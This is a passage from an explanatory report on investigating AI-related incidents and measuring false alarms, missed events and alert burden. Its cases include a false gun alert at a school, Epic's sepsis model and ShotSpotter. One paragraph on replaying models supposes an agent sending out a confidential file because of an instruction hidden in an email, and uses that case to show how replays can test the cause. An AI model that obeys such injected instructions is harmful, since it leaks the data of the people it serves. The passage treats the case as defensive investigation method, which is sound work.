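A timeline shows the order of events but not how they combined to cause harm, so investigators usually add a model. The most familiar is the "Swiss cheese" model, which the British psychologist James Reason developed in the 1990s. Each barrier is a slice of cheese, its weaknesses are holes, and harm gets through when the holes line up. Reason distinguished *active failures*, the errors of people at the scene, from *latent conditions*, the earlier decisions by designers and managers that make those errors likely or dangerous. The principal's missed text message was an active failure, while the decision to send alerts to 15 people by text, made long before October, was a latent condition.

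The model is easy to explain and draws attention away from the last person to touch the problem, but it can also lead people to assume that the slices are independent. If two reviewers each miss one error in 100 for unrelated reasons, both will miss one error in 10,000. If the same feature of a case misleads them both, they can both miss as many as one in 100, in which case the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed.

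Hoffmann gives an example from English-language tests for UK visas. Voice-recognition software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious, which should have alerted anyone to a fault in the software. Staff still invalidated more than half, even though two of them had to agree on each test. Hoffmann thinks they probably trusted the software too much and anchored their judgement on its result. Both would have started from the same result, so requiring two people to agree probably gave much less protection than it seemed to.

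Swiss cheese also fits Kenwood badly in one respect. The district's review had no hole that evening. The alert went around it.

### Fault trees and event trees

Trees can show such a detour because they set out the logic of the sequence. A *fault tree* starts from the harm and works backwards, joining causes with AND where the harm needs all of them and with OR where any one is enough. For Kenwood, an armed response to students without a gun needed all of the following:

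- The software flags a harmless object AND Omnilert's staff forward it.
- The principal treats the alert as live, because the cancellation never arrives OR she overlooks it OR she sees it and does not accept it.
- The resource officer AND the precinct act without checking the alert's status.

The dispute in the lawsuit is about the OR line. Resolving it would change the remedy, because a clearer notice helps with an overlooked cancellation but does little for a rejected one.

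An *event tree* runs forwards from a starting event and splits at each barrier into success and failure, so it can be used to calculate how often harm is expected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a district cancels 1,000 alerts. In 2% of cases an administrator misses the cancellation, in 10% of those the administrator calls the police, and in 90% of those the police send armed officers without checking whether the alert was cancelled. The expected number of armed responses is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.90, or 1.8. If the precinct adopts a status check that catches 90% of cancelled alerts, the last factor falls to 0.10 and the expected number to 0.2.

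The inputs are a weakness because nobody outside the district knows how often administrators miss a cancellation, and the district may not know either. Trees also treat each step as a plain success or failure in a fixed order, and leave out any route the analyst didn't think of. A tree drawn in September 2025 from the district's written procedure would have ended at "alert cancelled, no further action", with no branch for what followed. Trees also deal poorly with slow feedback, such as reviewers becoming less careful after months of false alerts.

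### Control structures

In STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), developed by MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, accidents come from inadequate control, and components that all work as specified can still combine to cause one. Someone who controls a process needs a way to act on it, feedback about its state, and a mental picture of that state, which Leveson calls a process model. Accidents can happen when the process model doesn't match the actual state.

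Her method for investigating accidents, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), has five parts. Investigators first gather the basic facts and define the hazard. They then draw the control structure, from the people at the scene up to managers and regulators. Next they examine why each controller's actions made sense at the time. Finally, they look for flaws that affect the whole structure, such as poor communication, and then propose improvements.

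At Kenwood, the safety office was supposed to control the police response by validating or cancelling alerts. The district also sent the alerts to principals "for awareness purposes". But the principal could reach an armed officer directly, so in practice she was a second controller of the police response. The procedure did not provide for this role, and she had worse feedback than the safety office. She believed there was a live threat at her own school after hours, and an enlarged photograph on a phone gave her no reason to think otherwise. Investigators using CAST would ask why the district sent alerts to people who had no part in the decision. They would ask the same about the ten police recipients.

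CAST explains more about Kenwood than the other models do, but a full analysis needs interviews, documents and people who know the method, and it produces no probabilities. Two teams can also draw the boundary differently, with one stopping at the district and the other including Omnilert's contract and the county's budget, and each can end up with a long, unranked list of flaws. A barrier table is enough for most incidents. CAST is worth the extra work when the barriers seem to have held and somebody came to harm anyway.

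### Coding what contributed

Coding turns a narrative into categories that someone can count. Hoffmann, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), offers a scheme based on cases from the AI Incident Database. It classifies the "chain of harm", the events between deployment and the harmful outcome, under six mechanisms:

- *Harm by design*: the developer built the system for a harmful purpose.
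- *AI misuse*: a user turns the system to harm against the developer's intentions.
- *Attacks on AI systems*: a cyberattack changes or blocks the system's behaviour.
- *AI failures*: the system makes an error, malfunctions, degrades or produces biased output.
- *Failures of human oversight*: the people and the machine, working as a team, fail to catch a problem.
- *Integration harm*: the system functions as intended, but its use in that particular setting causes harm.

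The scheme is based on more than 200 incidents that CSET had studied earlier. Those incidents were not a random sample, so Hoffmann then checked the categories against 200 chosen at random. She acknowledges that several mechanisms can operate at once, and that integration harm may be more common than it appears in the database, whose cases come from press reports.

Kenwood fits at least two of the mechanisms and arguably a third. The detection was an AI failure, the unseen cancellation was a failure of human oversight, and sending alerts to people with no role in the decision looks like integration harm. Yet the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1250* lists "AI" as the main cause and "lack of capability or robustness" as the type of risk. A machine made that classification, and the entry's three news reports date from the days after the event, before the inspector general published anything.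 A count of causes in the database would therefore include Kenwood as an AI error but not as a failure of people or procedures. Coders can avoid this by coding each step of the pathway and reopening the entry when investigators publish their findings.

Human coders disagree as well, and a simple percentage of agreement can hide how much. Suppose two people sort 100 incidents into device problems and use problems. Each finds 93 device problems and 7 use problems, and they agree on 90 of the 100 incidents. Two coders who assigned the labels at random in those proportions would agree about 87% of the time (0.93² + 0.07²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Of the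 12 incidents that at least one coder labelled as use problems, both coders gave that label to only 2.

### Safety events with medical devices

The 93 to 7 split comes from *More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang, Coiera and colleagues, 2023), which analysed 266 safety events involving medical devices that use machine learning. The events were reported between 2015 and October 2021 to MAUDE, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database of device problems. The researchers read each report and decided whether the problem lay in the device or in how someone had used it, what had contributed to it, and what its consequences were.

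Device problems made up 93% of the events and use problems 7%. Most events (66%) were hazards that could have led to harm, 16% involved actual harm and 4% were near misses. Use problems were about four times as likely as device problems to harm someone (relative risk 4.2, 95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). The data going into the device was the top contributor, in 82% of events, so "device problem" did not usually mean a bad algorithm.

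Device problems accounted for most of the harm, even though use problems were about four times as likely to cause it. Working back from the rounded percentages gives about 247 device problems, of which a little over 30 caused harm, and about 19 use problems, of which about 10 did. Differences in reporting may explain part of the fourfold ratio. Manufacturers have to report certain malfunctions even when nobody is hurt, while a nurse who misreads a screen and corrects herself has little reason to tell the FDA. The use problems that reach the database may therefore be the more serious ones.

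Later work covers more devices but gives less detail about causes. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found 489 adverse events for 36 of 691 devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. An event labeled "malfunction" was not necessarily the device's fault. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) examined 275 reported events for one blood glucose monitor, 231 of them labeled "malfunction", and found that many of the reports attributed the event to user error. In one, the user had inserted an expired cartridge of test strips. The same paper says it is often unclear whether a reported event was related to the AI, and that reading the narratives on a large scale is infeasible for now. Lyell and colleagues' hand-coded sample therefore remains the better evidence on device and use problems, although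 it ends in 2021, before language models were common in hospitals.

### The trouble with a single root cause

Many incident forms have a box for the root cause. The usual test for a cause is whether the harm would have happened without it, but several factors at Kenwood pass that test, so it can't identify a single root cause. The false detection and Omnilert's decision to forward the image were both necessary for the alert. Officers would probably have stayed away if the cancellation had not been missed, or if the call to the precinct had been checked.

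Investigators often choose a root cause by asking "why?" repeatedly until they reach an answer that seems basic, and where they stop depends on who is asking. Omnilert's statements end at the cancellation, after which others handled the matter. The district's remedies focus on staff who did not follow protocol, and the lawsuit names the vendor, the county, the school board, the principal, a safety official and police officers. Each of these parties is likely to choose a root cause for which someone else is responsible.

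The but-for test can also wrongly rule out causes. If two safeguards were both switched off, and either failure alone would have allowed the harm, then restoring only one would not have prevented it, so neither failure counts as a cause under the test.

Naming a single root cause can still be useful, because a team that lists 14 contributing factors may fix none of them, and sometimes one factor does dominate. In the Arkansas case, faulty handling of conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy produced wrong hours for a large share of beneficiaries, and correcting the calculation was plainly the main remedy. It is reasonable to call a factor the root cause when removing it would have prevented the incident and most others like it, regardless of who was on duty. The false detection at Kenwood does not meet this test, because no gun detector will stop producing false alerts. The loss of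 the cancellation comes closer, because making sure cancellations get through would protect students from every false alert that reviewers catch.

### Judging decisions after the outcome is known

The principal had no timeline, but anyone who reads the Kenwood timeline now sees the cancellation at 7:06 before the call at 7:17, which makes the call look careless. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows it, and Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in experiments in the 1970s. Knowing the outcome also affects how experts judge other people's work. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney gave 112 anaesthetists accounts of cases in which patients had been injured, and varied only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. When they changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share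 of "appropriate" ratings for the care fell by 31 percentage points.

A reviewer can guard against this by writing down what each person could see at each moment before assessing any decision, or by giving a colleague the facts up to 7:17 and asking what they would do. The reviewer can also imagine the opposite outcome. If the safety office had cancelled the alert by mistake and the student had been armed, the principal's call would have been the barrier that worked.

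### Replaying a model that varies

An investigator can often reproduce a fault in ordinary software by running it again with the same input. A language model may give a different answer to the same prompt, because it usually picks each word partly at random. Turning the randomness off does not always make the output repeatable, because servers process requests in groups, and the grouping can alter the rounding in the arithmetic enough to change a word. The provider may also have updated the model since the incident, and the web pages or files that an agent read may have changed.

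Investigators therefore have to repeat the replay and measure how often the harmful output occurs. Suppose it occurs once in 1,000 runs. The chance that none of 100 replays produces it is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90%, so its absence from those replays is weak evidence that the report was mistaken. Investigators would need about 3,000 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the output at least once. A replay that reproduces it shows that the model can behave that way under those conditions, but investigators need the original log to prove what happened on the day.

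Investigators can use replays to test what contributed to an incident. An investigator might suspect that an agent sent out a confidential file because of an instruction hidden in an email. The investigator can run the agent 200 times with the email in its inbox and 200 times without it, in a sealed copy of the original environment, and compare how often it sends the file. If the agent sends the file in 60 runs with the email and in one without, the email almost certainly contributed. Asking the agent why it sent the file is a poor substitute, because it generates a new answer that may not reflect what caused the action.

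## False alarms and the load they put on responders

The false alert at Kenwood did its harm in one evening, but most false alarms do harm gradually, because each one takes up a responder's time and makes the next alert easier to dismiss. The number of false alarms depends on a system's sensitivity, its specificity and the *base rate*, which is how common the event is among the cases the system checks.

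### Why rare events produce mostly false alarms

True alerts, as a share of all cases, equal sensitivity times the base rate. False alerts equal the share of non-cases that the system flags (1 − specificity) times the share of cases without the event (1 − base rate). PPV is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

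A well-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, from the health-records company Epic Systems. It scores hospital patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when a score reaches a threshold set by the hospital. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that an independent test found a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, with sepsis occurring in 7% of hospital stays.

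Out of 1,000 stays, 70 involve sepsis, and the model flags 23 of them. It also flags 17% of the other 930, which is 158. PPV is therefore 23 out of 181, or about 12.7%. The published figure is 12%, and the difference comes from rounding the base rate from 6.6% to 7%. Staff would have to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

The model was about twice as likely to flag a patient with sepsis as one without (33% against 17%). An alert raised the probability of sepsis from 6.6% to 12%. On a ward where only 2% of patients develop sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of 3.8%, or about 26 alerts per true case.

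The formula can give the wrong PPV if the sensitivity and specificity come from another hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a nine-hospital comparison in which the original model performed worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions. A higher base rate raises PPV if nothing else changes, but it is also harder to tell which very sick patients have sepsis.

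### Measuring the load

PPV gives no indication of how busy anyone is. Four other measures help with that:

- **Alerts per shift** is the number that one responder or team receives in a working shift. A PPV of 12% may be tolerable with two alerts a night and unworkable with 40.
- **Alerts per true case** is 1 divided by PPV. Hospital researchers call it the number needed to evaluate. The number of *false* alerts per true one is always one lower, so eight alerts per case means seven false ones.
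- **The alert-to-action ratio** is the number of alerts divided by the number that led to a defined action, such as a blood test. If 200 alerts lead to 25 blood tests, the ratio is 8. It shows how often people acted, but not whether they were right to.
- **Hours spent on unconfirmed alerts** is the number of such alerts times the average time each one takes, times the number of people who respond.

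### The 2021 Michigan validation

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published their test of Epic's sepsis model in June 2021. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. At a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts on 18% of hospitalisations and missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

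That is about 6,900 flagged stays, of which 843 involved sepsis. The whole hospital would have had about 11 newly flagged patients in each 12-hour shift, one or two of them with sepsis.

The figure of eight patients per case assumes that staff respond only to a patient's first alert, as Singh explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* gives 15 for this method, but a positive predictive value of 12% implies eight. The same article reports that staff would need 109 evaluations to find one case if they re-evaluated patients every time the score passed the threshold, looking for sepsis within the next four hours.

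An alert is most useful when staff have not already noticed the problem. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, roughly a fifth of all those whose treatment was late. This estimate uses Healthcare Innovation's report that 60% of the 1,709 sepsis cases the model missed still got timely antibiotics, which means about 680 did not. The researchers put the figure at 7% and treated it as a sign of low sensitivity, but 7% is the share of all 2,552 sepsis cases, so it understates how many of the late-treated patients the model flagged. Even so, staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each of the 183.

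### Epic's objections

Epic argued that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports the company's view that a low threshold suits a rapid response team that wants to "cast a wide net", while a higher one suits ward doctors and nurses. Epic also said that staff might have missed the 183 patients without the model.

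The objection is fair about alert burden, because a higher threshold would have produced fewer alerts. But the model would then have missed more cases than the 67% it already missed. The choice of threshold also does not explain the AUROC of 0.63, which does not depend on the threshold.

The disagreement about definitions is harder to settle. Epic used billing codes to identify sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. Epic's spokesperson pointed out in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that sepsis has no universally accepted definition. For judging alert burden, the Michigan approach to timing is better,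 because an alert that arrives after the doctor has ordered treatment adds work even if it is correct.

### The revised model

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' data. The 2021 results apply only to the old version, which is still in use. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations used the old version, and 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new one, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

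They tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. With each site's threshold set so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, PPV was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. This means that 74% to 87% of the patients the new version flagged, depending on the site, did not have sepsis.

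Michigan was one of the four sites. PPV there was 13%, close to the 12% in 2021, and the published values imply that the model flagged about 19% of patients, much as before. The staff's workload would therefore have been similar, but the model caught 60% of sepsis cases instead of 33%. The two tests defined sepsis differently, so this comparison is rough. The newer test also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because the model can't score them reliably. This excluded 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

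The other sites show how much the base rate affects PPV. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUROC, 0.92, and a specificity of 96%. Oregon Health & Science University had an AUROC of 0.85 and a specificity of 88%. Yet PPV was higher in Oregon, at 26% against 20%, because sepsis was more than three times as common there. A hospital that chose between models by comparing only PPVs from different places could easily pick the worse one.

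### What a change of threshold does

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals in 2024 without showing clinicians its scores. Of the 198,494 encounters, 5,832 included sepsis. The table compares two settings, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

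| | Threshold of 9 | Higher threshold, catching 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases flagged | About 4,800 | About 3,500 |
| Encounters flagged | About 42,000 | About 17,500 |
| PPV | 11.4% | 20% |
| Alerts per true case | 8.7 | 5 |
| Newly flagged patients per hospital in a 12-hour shift | About 14 | About 6 |

Raising the threshold would prevent about 24,500 alerts but miss about 1,300 more cases of sepsis, or one more missed case for about every 19 alerts avoided. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what staff do with an alert. A nurse can glance at 19 charts in less than an hour, but 19 courses of unnecessary antibiotics would be a serious harm.

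PPV also depends on the definition of a true case. Dutta and colleagues scored the same model against three standard definitions of sepsis. At balanced thresholds, PPV was 11.4% under Sepsis-3, 6.8% under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting, and 5.9% under one designed for public health surveillance.

### Counting patients or counting alerts

The new version recalculates every patient's score every 15 minutes, so one patient can pass the threshold dozens of times. In the four-site test, staff would have had to look at 4 to 8 alerts for each one that came before sepsis at any point in the stay. With the same model and thresholds, the number rose to between 21 and 35 when only alerts followed by sepsis within 12 hours counted, and to between 24 and 69 when the limit was four hours.

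The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a model in two ways on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Tufts system near Boston. Using each patient's highest score gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. Judging predictions hour by hour, according to whether sepsis followed within eight hours, gave an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one.

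Tuttle and colleagues argue that the patient-level method is biased. For patients with sepsis, it covers only the eight hours before onset, so it misses any earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis also tend to leave hospital sooner, which gives the model less time to flag them wrongly. The hourly method that Tuttle and colleagues use has its own limitation, because its results depend on the chosen time window. They also tested the version that Epic supplies before local training, so hospitals that train the model on their own data may get better results. The hourly count is closer to the alert burden a nurse experiences, but the patient count is more useful if the hospital uses the score only once per patient, for instance to put someone on a watch list.

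### ShotSpotter in New York

Police face a similar problem with gunshot detection. ShotSpotter is a network of acoustic sensors meant to detect gunfire, and the New York City Police Department (NYPD) has more than 2,000 of them across about 90 square miles. In 2024, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* examined how well the NYPD monitored the system.

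ShotSpotter's software detects a sound, locates it and makes a first classification. An employee at the company's review centre then examines the recording and confirms or changes the result, ideally within 60 seconds. Most sounds are filtered out at this stage, and the NYPD sends officers to the rest. The auditors' figures therefore reflect the software and its reviewers together, and the software's own PPV could be much lower.

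The auditors first looked at July and September 2022, when police confirmed 20% and 17% of alerts as shootings. Because these shares were low, they added January to June 2023, when the monthly share ranged from 8% to 13%. The auditors chose the months by judgement and did not claim that the results hold for other periods.

In June 2023, the month examined most closely, police confirmed 122 of 940 alerts (13%) as shootings, classed 47 (5%) as unfounded, for example because the noise was firecrackers, and could not confirm the other 771 (82%). Officers spent an average of 20 minutes on each unfounded alert and 32 minutes on each unconfirmed one. That totals 426.9 hours, or about 36 twelve-hour shifts, and twice that if two officers attended. For each confirmed shooting, officers therefore spent at least three and a half hours on other alerts. The NYPD replied that the alerts require no overtime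 because officers already on patrol answer them, but those officers are still unavailable for other work during those hours.

The department did not track this time. Its contract with ShotSpotter measures something else, with a target of 90% for the following ratio:

alerts sent / (alerts sent + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed)

This formula counts every alert as a success, whether or not anyone fired a gun. In February 2022, ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts in Manhattan, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed 5, for a score of 78%. Another 100 alerts caused by fireworks would have raised the score to 87%, which gives the vendor a poor incentive. From January to June 2023, the company met the target in all five boroughs, while police confirmed at most 13% of its alerts.

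Manhattan was the exception in 2022, when ShotSpotter fell short there in 8 of 12 months. The company blamed noise, building density and the type of construction in Harlem, and said it had moved and replaced sensors.

The NYPD's main argument for ShotSpotter is that it gets officers to the scene faster. In June 2023, officers arrived an average of 3 minutes 50 seconds after a ShotSpotter alert and 5 minutes 28 seconds after a 911 call about shots outdoors, a difference of 1 minute 38 seconds. The difference in public data was about five minutes, but that comparison used all critical 911 calls, including robberies and burglaries. The NYPD objected to the auditors' smaller figure, arguing that witnesses may wait several minutes before they call, while ShotSpotter's alert went out an average of 43 seconds after the sound. The real advantage is probably larger than the auditors' figure, though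 nobody knows by how much.

The auditors recommended that the NYPD not renew the contract at the end of 2024 without a more thorough evaluation. The department disagreed and said losing the system might endanger the public.

### Unconfirmed alerts and false alerts

The NYPD also rejected confirmed shootings as a measure of performance, arguing that officers often find no evidence even when a gun was fired. Someone may fire into the air and leave with the casings, or a witness may come forward a week later. The department records only the result of the first investigation. The auditors agreed that shootings could be confirmed later and said the NYPD should collect that data.

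PPV for June 2023 was somewhere between 13%, if none of the 771 unconfirmed alerts was gunfire, and 95%, if all of them were. Leaving them out gives 72% (122 of 169), but this assumes that the unconfirmed alerts resemble the resolved ones. An evaluator should report all three categories and the full range. Even the 13% is slightly uncertain, because a 911 call reporting a shooting was enough for the NYPD to confirm an alert, and callers can also mistake fireworks for gunfire.

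The department could narrow the range without investigating all 771 unconfirmed alerts. It could take a random sample of 100, have independent analysts listen to the recordings without knowing what officers found, and check nearby cameras and later police reports. Mixing in recordings of known gunshots and fireworks would show how accurate the analysts are.

An officer who responds to an alert, searches a street for half an hour and finds nothing has spent that time whether or not the gunfire was real, and residents have had police arrive looking for a gunman. Unconfirmed alerts can still have some benefit, since it is useful for police to know that a corner has regular gunfire. But callers also reported 89 of the 122 confirmed shootings to 911, so ShotSpotter was the only immediate source for 33, or one for about every 28 alerts.

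Hospitals have a milder version of the problem. Epic pointed out that a low threshold also catches patients who are deteriorating for reasons other than sepsis. Those alerts count as false in a test, although a doctor might find them useful. Under Sepsis-3, an alert might also count as false if it helped doctors treat a patient before any organ was affected.

### Alert fatigue

*Alert fatigue* is a decline in people's response to alerts after they have received many, especially false or repeated ones. It has at least two causes, which need different remedies. One is distrust, which grows as people learn that most alerts are wrong. Another is overload, when responders believe the alerts but don't have time to check them all.

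Laboratory experiments that the psychologist James Bliss and colleagues published in 1995 found evidence of distrust in alarms. Most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. A nurse who did the same when 12% of alarms were true would ignore most of the real cases, though nurses have more to lose from a miss than volunteers do.

Evidence from clinics is more mixed. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied reminders shown to primary-care clinicians in electronic records. Acceptance fell by about 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit, and it also fell as the share of repeated reminders rose. But they found no sign that clinicians became less responsive to a newly introduced alert over time, so the number of reminders and their repetition may matter more than how long clinicians have used a system. Overriding a drug alert can be the right decision, so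 doctors' frequent overrides are not always a sign of fatigue, though they are often cited as evidence of it.

None of the sepsis validations measured fatigue. In 2021, the Michigan team inferred it from the number of alerts. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that 24 false alerts for every true one would probably be unsustainable, but no clinician saw the alerts in their study.

A more sensitive setting can lead staff to act on fewer sepsis cases if the extra alerts make them less attentive. At Mass General Brigham's higher threshold, the model catches 60% of cases. If staff responded properly to 90% of those alerts, they would act on 54% of cases. At the threshold of 9, the model catches 82%, but if the extra alerts reduced the response rate to 60%, staff would act on only 49%. The lower threshold is better only if they respond properly to more than about 66% of alerts. These response rates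 are invented, and a hospital would need to measure its own.

Busy shifts have sicker patients and less time per patient, which could slow responses whatever the number of alerts, so comparing them with quiet shifts would not isolate the effect of alert volume. Hospitals could better isolate it by randomly assigning wards to a higher or lower alert threshold for a month and comparing how quickly staff respond to alerts above the higher threshold, which both groups would receive. They would also need to keep monitoring alert volume. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes a significant jump in sepsis alerts early in the pandemic, although the hospitals had fewer patients.

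The usual remedy for repeated alerts is to mute them for a while after the first one. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence and found that it greatly reduced the number of alerts, but PPV remained low. When Tuttle and colleagues tried the same silence, AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think early false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis had triggered silences that blocked later true alerts. A hospital could let an alert through during the silence if the patient's score rises sharply, but it should first test the rule on past records and count both the true and the false alerts the rule would have blocked.

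## Missed events and gaps in coverage

Missed events are harder to find than false alarms. Someone checks a false alarm and finds nothing, which reveals the error, but when the system misses an event, there is no alert to check. The alert log looks the same as it would if nothing had happened, so the evaluator has to learn about the event from another source.

Hospitals often have a record of events that doesn't depend on the model's alerts. Doctors diagnose sepsis whether or not a model raises an alert, so the Michigan team could count the cases that Epic's model had missed. A school that uses cameras to look for guns has no comparable record. Suppose the software flags 100 people in a year, and staff search only those people and find guns on 30 of them. Their records will contain 30 detections and no misses, so sensitivity will appear to be 100%, even if another 300 people carried guns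 past the cameras.

### Coverage, uptime and sensitivity

A system can miss an event because the event happened out of its sight, because the system was not working at the time, or because it was working and failed to flag what was in view. The chance of catching an event is therefore a product:

share of events caught = coverage × uptime × sensitivity within coverage

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people bring guns into a district's schools on 100 occasions. On 40 of them the gun comes into clear view of a camera, so coverage is 40%. The system is running on 38 of those 40 occasions (95%), and it flags the gun on 34 of the 38 (about 90%). The system therefore catches 34 of the 100 guns, although the vendor can truthfully advertise a sensitivity of 90%. Raising sensitivity to 99% would catch three or four more, while adding enough cameras to double coverage would catch another 34.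 If people review the alerts before anyone acts, the overall catch rate must also be multiplied by the share of true alerts they pass on.

The multiplication is exact only if each share is calculated from the events that remain after the previous one. Average uptime can therefore be misleading. A system that works 99% of the time is down for about seven hours a month, and if it tends to fail when overloaded, those hours may contain far more than 1% of the events.

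Uptime measurements also have to cover the alarms. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of failures in a working AI agent system, describes a nine-hour outage of the gateway that carried all of the system's traffic. Three independent alarms should have reported it, but a quiet-hours filter blocked the messages, including those on the emergency channel. Another check only logged a warning, and a restart script reported success without verifying that the gateway worked. In a separate incident, the program that watched for faults stopped and stayed down for seven days, about 8% of a quarter, because nothing was monitoring it. The operators now have it update a file at regular intervals, and an independent job checks the file's age. They also require alerts to travel by a route that the failing component can't take down.

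### The shooting at Antioch High School

On 22 January 2025, a student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, killing another student and then himself. The school's cameras fed video to Omnilert's gun-detection software, the same product that flagged the bag of Doritos at Kenwood nine months later. The software raised no alert for the shooter's pistol. The district and the vendor both confirm this and attribute it to where he was, but their accounts differ in an important way.

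Sean Braisted, the district's spokesperson, said the shooter was too far away, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025). In an email to CNN, quoted in a CNN report that ABC 17 News carried, he referred to the shooter's "position and location relative to our cameras". Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, told Gizmodo that the weapon "was not visible" and that the system had not failed to recognise it.

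If no camera had a view of the gun, the miss was a gap in coverage, and only more or better-placed cameras would have helped. "Too far away" could also mean that the gun was in the picture but too small for the software to identify. That would be a failure of sensitivity, unless the district and the vendor had agreed on a maximum distance. Two reviewers could settle the question by going through the footage frame by frame. If either could identify the gun, the software had something to detect.

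An outage is a less likely explanation. Techdirt's *Gun Detection Tech Fails To Detect Gun, Prevent School Shooting* reports the district's statement that the system raised an alarm when police and school officers arrived with their weapons. The system was therefore running soon after the shooting and could detect a gun somewhere in the building, though this is little evidence of what it could view in the cafeteria.

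Coverage should be defined before an incident, because a vendor that can define it afterwards can blame every miss on poor visibility and keep a perfect sensitivity. A district can also measure coverage. With the school empty and the police informed, someone could carry a replica gun to 30 places where students gather, and reviewers could count the places where a camera shows it clearly. They should repeat the test with the replica in a backpack. NewsChannel 5 reports that images allegedly show the shooter with a backpack in which he is believed to have kept the pistol. The school had no metal detectors, so neither the cameras nor any other device could have found the gun as long as it stayed in the bag.

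Safe Schools for Alex, a campaign group founded by the father of a boy killed in the 2018 Parkland shooting, argues that a product which works only when a gun is clearly visible at the right angle is not what the company sold. The district had agreed to pay $1 million over two years. The group is in effect objecting to the difference between the 90% and the 34% in the example above. Buyers can guard against this by asking for both numbers.

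### AI failures that nobody monitors

At Antioch, the system missed a gun. An operator can also miss a fault in the AI system itself, because no alarm exists for it. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the infrastructure behind language models, divides them into loud and silent. A loud fault produces a crash, an error code or a failed health check. A silent fault might drop part of a conversation or substitute a cheaper model while the service keeps answering at normal speed. Engineers mostly find and fix loud faults, because ordinary monitoring detects them.

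*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classed 19 of 36 publicly documented AI incidents as silent, meaning that no alert fired and somebody found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. This 53% share is not a reliable estimate for AI failures in general, because Bajaj assigned the labels and the cases came from sources such as court records, regulators and the press. Outages that engineers fix within minutes seldom appear in those sources, and failures that nobody discovers can't be counted.

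Bajaj's more useful suggestion is an alert-coverage matrix, which sets the ways a system can fail against the alerts that would reveal them. For a language-model service, it might look like this:

| Failure | Error and delay alarms | Automatic checks on answers | Scheduled test questions | Staff review of a random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The service is down | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The provider substitutes a weaker model | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
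| The service drops earlier parts of a conversation | No | No | Yes, if a test has several turns | Sometimes |
| An answer cites a source that does not exist | No | Yes, if the check looks sources up | Sometimes | Yes |
| An answer reveals personal data | No | Yes, for fixed formats such as phone numbers | No | Sometimes |
| Alerts go to a team that has disbanded | No | No | Only if someone follows a test alert to the end | No |

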